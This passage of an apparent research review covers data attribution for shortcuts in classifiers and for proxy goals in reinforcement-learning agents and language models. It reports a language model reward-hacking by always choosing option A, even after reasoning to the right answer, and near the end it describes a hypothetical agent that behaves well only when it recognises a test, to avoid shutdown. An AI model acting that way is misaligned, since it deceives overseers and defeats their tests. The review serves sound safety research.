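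An edit that changes the bird as well as the background is worse than one that changes nothing. Alavi simulated such edits on the photographs with watermarks by swapping in a bird of the other class and keeping the old label. When the edits randomised only the background, making 5% of them faulty lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. In most of the faulty images the watermark still matched the label but the bird did not, so the network learned to rely on the watermark. A faulty test image would also be a problem for attribution, because the method would look for training examples that explain a correct prediction.

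### Concepts as targets

A target does not have to be a prediction. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, use a direction v in a network's internal activations that corresponds to a concept. The target is how strongly the input x activates that direction:

$$f(\theta) = v^\top a(x;\theta)$$

where a(x; θ) is the vector of activations in one layer. The influence function then estimates how each training example affects this activation, using the same formula as for a margin.

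Kowal and colleagues developed the method for traits of language models, which no single answer captures well. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful, such as bad medical advice. They then deleted the examples that scored highest for an "evil" direction and trained again. On all four datasets, this reduced the trait more than deleting examples chosen with ordinary influence functions did.

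One of their examples suggests why. For a question about taking revenge, ordinary influence functions pointed to training data about legal terms and tax relief, apparently because the answer contained legal-sounding phrases. The concept target pointed to data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

They also show that ignoring the Hessian and the differences between inputs reduces the method to comparing activations with the concept direction. The simplest version scores a training example by vᵀa(x) and can run before any fine-tuning. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, instead of 1,170 seconds. On a real set of assistant conversations, training on the 5% of examples that this version rated safest gave the same capability score as training on all of them and lowered the harmfulness score from about 2.3 to 0.8. This version was less reliable when the harmful training data looked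 unlike the trait, as with wrong answers to maths problems.

For a shortcut, the obvious choice would be a direction for "water background", which a developer could find from any collection of lake photographs, without needing images of waterbirds on land. Kowal and colleagues did not test this. A network can represent water without using it to classify birds, just as Kirichenko and colleagues found networks that had learned the bird's shape but gave it too little weight in the last layer. Training examples that strengthen the water direction are therefore not necessarily the ones that make the network rely on it. A better target would be the change in the predicted label when one removes that direction from the activations. A developer would still have to suspect that the network relies on water before choosing this direction.

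## From shortcuts in classifiers to proxy goals in agents

An agent, such as a program that plays a video game, chooses a sequence of actions instead of a single label. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward for some outcomes, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent's counterpart of a shortcut is a proxy goal, which coincides with the rewarded goal in the training environment but differs from it elsewhere.

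### What goal misgeneralization is

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent keeps its capabilities in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the rewarded one. To make "pursues a goal" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's trajectory τ, meaning the sequence of states and actions it went through:

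$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The left sum is over possible goals R, and the right sum is over "devices" d, which are fixed rules for reacting to an observation. The weights η are prior probabilities. An agent's goal has misgeneralized if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and its trajectories are, on average, more probable under the goals than under the devices.

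This test worked as intended in a small grid world. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that kept walking to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for one that wandered at random until it hit a memorised path. The calculations soon become intractable in larger environments, so in practice researchers watch what the agent does and look for a goal that would explain it.

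Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the definition to any learning system and add the condition that the model must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. They count a model as capable if a little further tuning would make it achieve that goal. One of their agents had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to follow an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and kept incurring penalties, although it could observe them.

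A wrongly specified reward is a separate problem, in which the agent does what the reward encourages and the designers wanted something else.

| Failure | Reward function | Reward earned in the new environment | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of capability | Correct | Low | Incompetent |
| Wrongly specified reward | Wrong | Often high | Competent, towards what the reward describes |
| Goal misgeneralization | Correct | Low | Competent, towards a proxy goal |

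One system can suffer from both a wrong reward and a misgeneralized goal, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out.

### CoinRun

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates the levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still ran competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

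Adding levels with moved coins to the training set reduced the failure. Making them 2% of the set, or about 2,000 levels, greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and larger shares helped more. Langosco and colleagues counted a failure only when the agent reached the end without the coin, so agents that died earlier did not distort the result. They also calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Even agents that had never seen a moved coin in training missed the visible coin less often than this baseline, so they were not completely indifferent to it.

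The agents had two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different proxies. The critic predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic predicted the most reward just in front of the wall, but the actor kept running right and passed through it in all 114 cases. In training, being at the wall, moving right and getting the coin had all been equivalent goals.

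An agent can adopt a proxy that does not match the reward perfectly. In another game, Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped the agent earn more reward. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the proxy was easier to learn because the agent came across keys more often than it earned rewards.

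### Levels that separate the goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the theory behind these results. It calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. On a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return on the true goal (total reward, with later rewards counting for less) by more than an amount C.

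Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and β of the levels after deployment. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others. Its average shortfalls can therefore be

$$\text{training: at most } \alpha, \qquad \text{deployment: more than } \beta C$$

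Real training stops within a margin ε of the best average return. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at this policy, and its poor performance appears only after deployment. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible. How likely it is depends on which goals are easier for the network to learn, which the theorem does not cover.

The remedy that Abdel Sadek and colleagues study is to train on the levels with the highest regret. Regret is the gap between the best possible return on level θ and the return V that the policy π achieves there:

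$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose expected regret is smallest under the worst distribution of levels Λ:

$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\, G(\pi;\theta)$$

In their setting the policy can see the whole level, so zero regret is attainable everywhere. A policy within ε of the optimum therefore has an expected regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, even one containing only distinguishing levels. This approach is close to Group DRO with every level as its own group, so it needs no group labels. Regret is also a safer measure than low return, because an adversary that looked for low returns could fill the training set with levels that offer little reward to any policy.

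The experiments used three grid worlds in which a mouse looks for cheese or opens chests. With standard training, the mouse pursued the proxy until levels that distinguish it from the intended goal made up about 10% of the training set in two environments and 1% in the third. Regret-based methods, which store high-regret levels and train on them, needed fewer of these distinguishing levels. In the environment where the cheese is usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods were robust when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the training set.

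The strongest method also edited stored levels and calculated the best possible return exactly. It was robust in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. Exact calculation is rarely possible outside toy environments. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead estimated the best possible return from the highest return so far, the method did worse than standard training on Keys and Chests. The agent seldom earned a high return by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimate made those levels look less important than they were.

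### A language model that learned to choose option A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar reported a language-model counterpart of CoinRun in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026). They used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 multiple-choice maths problems in which the correct answer was always option A, then tested them on 135 problems with the answers in random positions. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about the level of guessing. After training on the same problems with shuffled answers, it chose A 33% of the time and got 67% right. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, while the larger Qwen2.5 models were mostly unaffected.

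Some models still worked out the right answer and then chose A. According to a second language model that judged the reasoning, Qwen2.5-3B did this on 66% of the test problems, compared with 6% after training with shuffled answers. A stricter check for the correct number in the reasoning gave 19%, so the true rate is uncertain. Either way, the model could still do the maths. It resembled the image networks that had learned a bird's shape but gave it too little weight in the last layer.

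"Choose A" is barely a goal, and one could equally call it a classifier's shortcut, but it did carry over to new material. On one question with a harmful option, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose that option in 84% of samples when it was in position A and never when it was in position B.

### Predicting the goal from the training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ask which goal an agent will pursue given its training. They trained 298 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, some in one stage and some in two stages with different objects. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first.

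The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score per object predicted the preferred object in 90% of pairs not used to fit the scores. Shape usually mattered more than colour. After a second stage with a different goal, agents still placed some value on features they had learned to value in the first stage.

Their model of this process gives an object with features φ the value φ · Sw. The vector w holds ten numbers that change during training, and the matrix S describes how readily the network learns each feature and confuses it with others. Training on a goal object with features φ_g moves w just far enough to bring that object's value to a fixed level c:

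$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{c - \phi_g\cdot Sw}{\lVert S^\top\phi_g\rVert^2}\; S^\top\phi_g$$

The model predicted the agents' preferences well, using 57 fitted parameters shared by all the agents. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the preferences of agents with two.

This is a coarse kind of data attribution. One can predict how removing a stage of training would change the agent's preferences by leaving that stage out of the calculation. But the model cannot distinguish between episodes within a stage. Ignoring the order of the stages made its predictions only slightly worse, even though order noticeably affected some agents. Each agent trained only once, so chance may account for some of the differences between them.

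### The analogy, spelled out

The argument for applying data attribution to proxy goals is by analogy with shortcuts in classifiers. If the parts of the two problems correspond, a method that finds the training photographs that led a classifier to rely on water should also find the training experience that led an agent to habitually run past the coin.

| Classifier | Agent |
|---|---|
| Spurious feature (water behind the bird) | Proxy goal (the end of the level) |
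| Majority example | Non-distinguishing level |
| Counterexample | Distinguishing level |
| Worst-group accuracy | Success on distinguishing levels |
| Deleting examples and retraining | Deleting levels or episodes and retraining |

A spurious feature is in the image, and a wrong label shows directly that the feature misled the classifier. A goal is an interpretation of an agent's behaviour, and one action usually fits many goals. In CoinRun, an agent that moves right may be seeking the coin, the wall or the end of the level, or it may be fleeing an enemy. Attributing the probability of moving right to training episodes would mix those that taught the agent to run and jump with those that taught it where to go.

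The target should therefore come from situations in which the candidate goals require different actions. Moving the coin distinguished "get the coin" from "reach the end", but distinguishing "move right" from "be at the wall" required a permeable wall. So a developer needs a list of possible proxies in advance, much as D3M's user must already suspect that the classifier relies on the background.

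The theory best supports the step from counterexamples in classifiers to distinguishing levels in agents, because both have little effect on the average that training optimises when they are rare. However, the percentages don't carry over from one setting to another. Waterbirds classifiers fail with 5% counterexamples, CoinRun agents improve greatly with 2% moved coins, and some of the mice needed about 10%.

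Counterexamples also give classifiers and agents different feedback. A classifier receives the label for a photograph of a waterbird on land whatever it predicts, but an agent in a level with a moved coin learns about the coin only if it happens to touch it. If the agent runs past, it gets no reward and nothing to indicate what it missed, so the same level may be useful early in training and nearly useless later.

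The original CoinRun training set had no such levels. Like a set in which every waterbird is on water, it cannot determine which goal is right. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if two goals have the same optimal policies throughout training, a fully capable agent with the wrong goal fits the training just as well as one with the right goal.

**Worst-group accuracy and success.** An agent may have a low success rate on levels with moved coins because it ignores coins or because it keeps dying. These failures have different causes, so the attribution target should count only levels on which the agent survives, or record the two outcomes separately. Otherwise, attribution might return the episodes that made the agent worse at surviving.

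**Deleting the data** is the weakest step because an agent generates its own training data, and because the training signal for its actions depends partly on a learned critic's estimates.

### When the agent generates its own data

Online reinforcement learning alternates between collecting episodes and updating the agent. Removing an episode from the third round slightly changes the agent that collects the fourth, which changes the episodes in that round and in every round after it. By contrast, deleting one photograph from a classifier's training set leaves the others unchanged.

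An agent's behaviour can also cause the distribution shift. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on short episodes in which monsters were nearly always present and collecting shields was a good strategy. In longer episodes, the agent destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it should have collected apples.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, the first study of data attribution for online reinforcement learning, avoid the problem by looking at one round at a time. Within a round the data are fixed, so they can apply TracIn to each record z (one step of an episode), summing over the updates j that use it:

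$$I(z) = \sum_j \big\langle \nabla f(\theta_j),\ \nabla L(\theta_j, z)\big\rangle$$

Here L is the training objective and f is the target, either the log-probability of a chosen action or a stand-in for the agent's expected return. Discarding records with negative scores in every round let agents match standard training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds, depending on the environment. The researchers acknowledge that the scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, because they ignore everything that happens after the round.

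Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, define the missing counterfactual: remove one record from one update, carry on training with newly collected data, and measure the change in the target. They estimate it by tracking Δ, the shift in the parameters that the removal causes, from each update j to the next:

$$\Delta_j = A_j\,\Delta_{j-1} + B_j\,\Delta_0$$

The matrix A_j carries the shift through later updates on the same data. B_j adds the effect of collecting different data, which depends on Δ₀, the shift at the start of the round. To test the estimates, Liu and colleagues retrained agents over two consecutive rounds in two simulated walking tasks and computed the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects:

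| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF without the data-collection term | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF, complete | 0.192 | 0.218 |

The data-collection term added almost nothing over two rounds. If it stayed that small over more rounds, the familiar methods for fixed datasets would lose little. But in two rounds a removal can change the collected data only once, and a CoinRun agent goes through thousands of rounds. Liu and colleagues derive an upper limit on the term's relative size that grows with the number of rounds, and they caution that the term "need not" be small in general.

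It could plausibly be large for proxy goals. An agent that has begun to run past coins will collect fewer episodes in which it touches one, so the proxy reduces the data that could correct it. The scores of about 0.2 are low in any case, though noise between training runs may partly explain this.

Both studies mainly apply their methods to speed up training. A filter built on RL-IF matched the performance of standard training with 43% fewer collected episodes on average. These filters target the agent's return on the kind of levels it trains on, as estimated by its own critic. In CoinRun, running to the end earns the full reward on those levels, so such a filter would count episodes as helpful when they teach the proxy, and might even make the agent learn the proxy sooner.

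### The critic as a source of labels

In supervised learning, the label is part of the training example. In the algorithm these studies use, the closest thing to a label is the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted. Training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Hu and colleagues found that the most harmful records mostly had wrong advantages. In FrozenLake, a simple navigation game, they estimated the true advantages by continuing the game many times from the same situation. In many of the harmful records, the recorded advantage had the opposite sign from this estimate, so training discouraged good moves and encouraged bad ones. The critic had misestimated the advantages in these records, though the agent's experience was sound.

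An episode can thus contribute to a proxy goal in two ways. It can make the actor run right more often, or it can raise the value the critic assigns to the wall, which then affects the advantages in thousands of other episodes. A score computed from the actor's gradient alone misses the effect through the critic. Deleting the episode and retraining captures both effects but doesn't separate them.

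### Attribution to trajectories and demonstrations

Attribution is easier when the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024), a reproducibility study, describes a method for this setting that Deshmukh and colleagues proposed in 2023. The method groups similar trajectories into clusters, trains a new agent without each cluster in turn, and checks which omission changes the agent's decision. *TREX* (2026) gives the usual reason for working with trajectories instead of single records, which is that an agent's decision typically results from a sequence of past experiences.

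Tracing a proxy goal to whole trajectories may be too coarse. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) argue that a long trajectory can contain several distinct behaviours, so they attribute decisions to shorter segments. For example, an agent may learn from one CoinRun episode both to jump over a saw and to keep heading right, but only heading right is part of the proxy goal.

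An experiment with a robot arm seems to be the closest anyone has come to tracing a proxy goal. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) trained the robot to imitate human demonstrations of taking a book from a shelf. The robot was supposed to pull the book out horizontally if nothing lay on top and vertically if another book did. Horizontal and vertical pulls were equally common in the data, but most horizontal pulls took place in front of a white background. The trained robot then often pulled horizontally in front of a white background even when another book was on top, which made that book fall.

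CUPID lets the trained robot attempt the task several times and gives each attempt τ a result R(τ) of 1 for success or −1 for failure. The influence of a demonstration ξ on the expected result is

$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right]$$

where H is the length of a trajectory and ψ is the ordinary influence of one demonstrated action a in state s on the probability of one of the robot's own actions. Demonstrations that made the robot's actions in failed attempts more likely get a negative score. After filtering out half of the demonstrations and retraining, the robot succeeded in 84% of 25 attempts instead of 44%. Many of the discarded demonstrations were horizontal pulls in front of a white background.

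A rival method that trained classifiers to recognise failed attempts wrongly attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was merely present in them. The contrast suggests that influence can identify a cause that resemblance alone misses, although 25 attempts give only a rough estimate.

Agia and colleagues trained their robot on fixed demonstrations, without a reward or a critic, so it is closer to a classifier than to a CoinRun agent. It also learned a wrong cue for choosing between two movements, rather than a wrong goal. No published study appears to have traced a proxy goal from online reinforcement learning to the training episodes that produced it.

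### How one could trace the proxy in CoinRun

Such a study is feasible with existing tools. The most important choice is to delete levels instead of episodes. Deleting an episode is hard to define because the agent's later data change as well. Researchers can instead remove a level from the game and retrain the agent from scratch, which includes every effect on the critic and on later data.

1. Build a training set of 100,000 levels in which about 1% have moved coins, and check that agents still often run past the coin. The right share probably lies below the 2% that largely prevented the failure.
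2. Sort the levels with the coin at the end into a few dozen kinds, for example by length, number of enemies, and how early the coin comes into view.
3. Train about 100 agents, each on a random half of the kinds, and test them on new levels with moved coins. Record how often they take the coin, reach the end without it, or die.
4. Fit a linear datamodel that predicts the share of coins taken, among levels the agent survives, from the kinds of level it trained on. A datamodel needs no gradients, so this share can serve as the target directly.
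5. Delete 10,000 levels of the kinds that the datamodel blames most, retrain with ten random seeds, and compare the result with deleting 10,000 random levels that also have the coin at the end.

The comparison in the last step has to use levels with the coin at the end, because deleting any 10,000 of them raises the share of levels with moved coins from 1% to 1.1%. If deleting the blamed levels makes no more difference than deleting the random ones, the proxy probably depends about equally on all levels with the coin at the end, or the datamodel is wrong. Planting a shortcut in a known kind of level would help to tell these explanations apart.

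Langosco and colleagues needed about 30 hours on one graphics processor to train each agent. At that rate, the 100 agents for the datamodel would take 3,000 hours and the final comparison another 600. That is modest for a research group, but the same design would take too much compute for a large language model.

One could also delete the levels blamed for the failure from the actor's training but keep them in the critic's. If the agent still ran to the wall, the proxy goal would more likely be in the critic than in the actor.

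### Whether classifiers are a useful small-scale model

The best argument for studying classifiers before agents is that they present an easier version of the same problem. The data are fixed and include the labels, and retraining a model a hundred times is feasible. If an attribution method misjudges the joint effect of deleting many photographs in Waterbirds, we have little reason to trust it in CoinRun, where deletion has further consequences. A method's failures on classifiers should therefore carry over to agents more reliably than its successes.

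Some methods that work for classifiers also work for agents. Training on the worst cases helps in both settings, and influence functions revealed a spurious correlation in robot demonstrations. Shah and colleagues treat goal misgeneralization as part of a broader robustness problem that includes spurious correlations.

The argument against comparing classifiers to agents is that more competent systems fail differently. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned, biased model of reward. Improving its model of the world would make it less clumsy in new situations, but also better at pursuing the wrong goal. In classifiers, better features have mostly helped, because refitting the last layer was then enough to repair the shortcut.

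Shah and colleagues also discuss a hypothetical case in which a capable agent could behave well in training because it has worked out that its developers would shut it down for behaving badly. Such an agent would pass every test level that it recognised as a test, so the developers would have no failure to trace to training examples. Waterbirds has no equivalent, because a classifier's answer to a photograph does not depend on whether it is being tested.

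The scale of large models also makes tracing harder. Brown and Young's agents kept values from an earlier training stage, and broad habits in the language model OLMo 3 mostly persisted after deletion of the fine-tuning examples that seemed to teach them. If proxy goals in large models behave like those habits, the relevant data may lie in a training stage that was never searched. Waterbirds is a fair model of an agent with one known proxy and one training stage, but its results are less informative about systems that differ more from that description.
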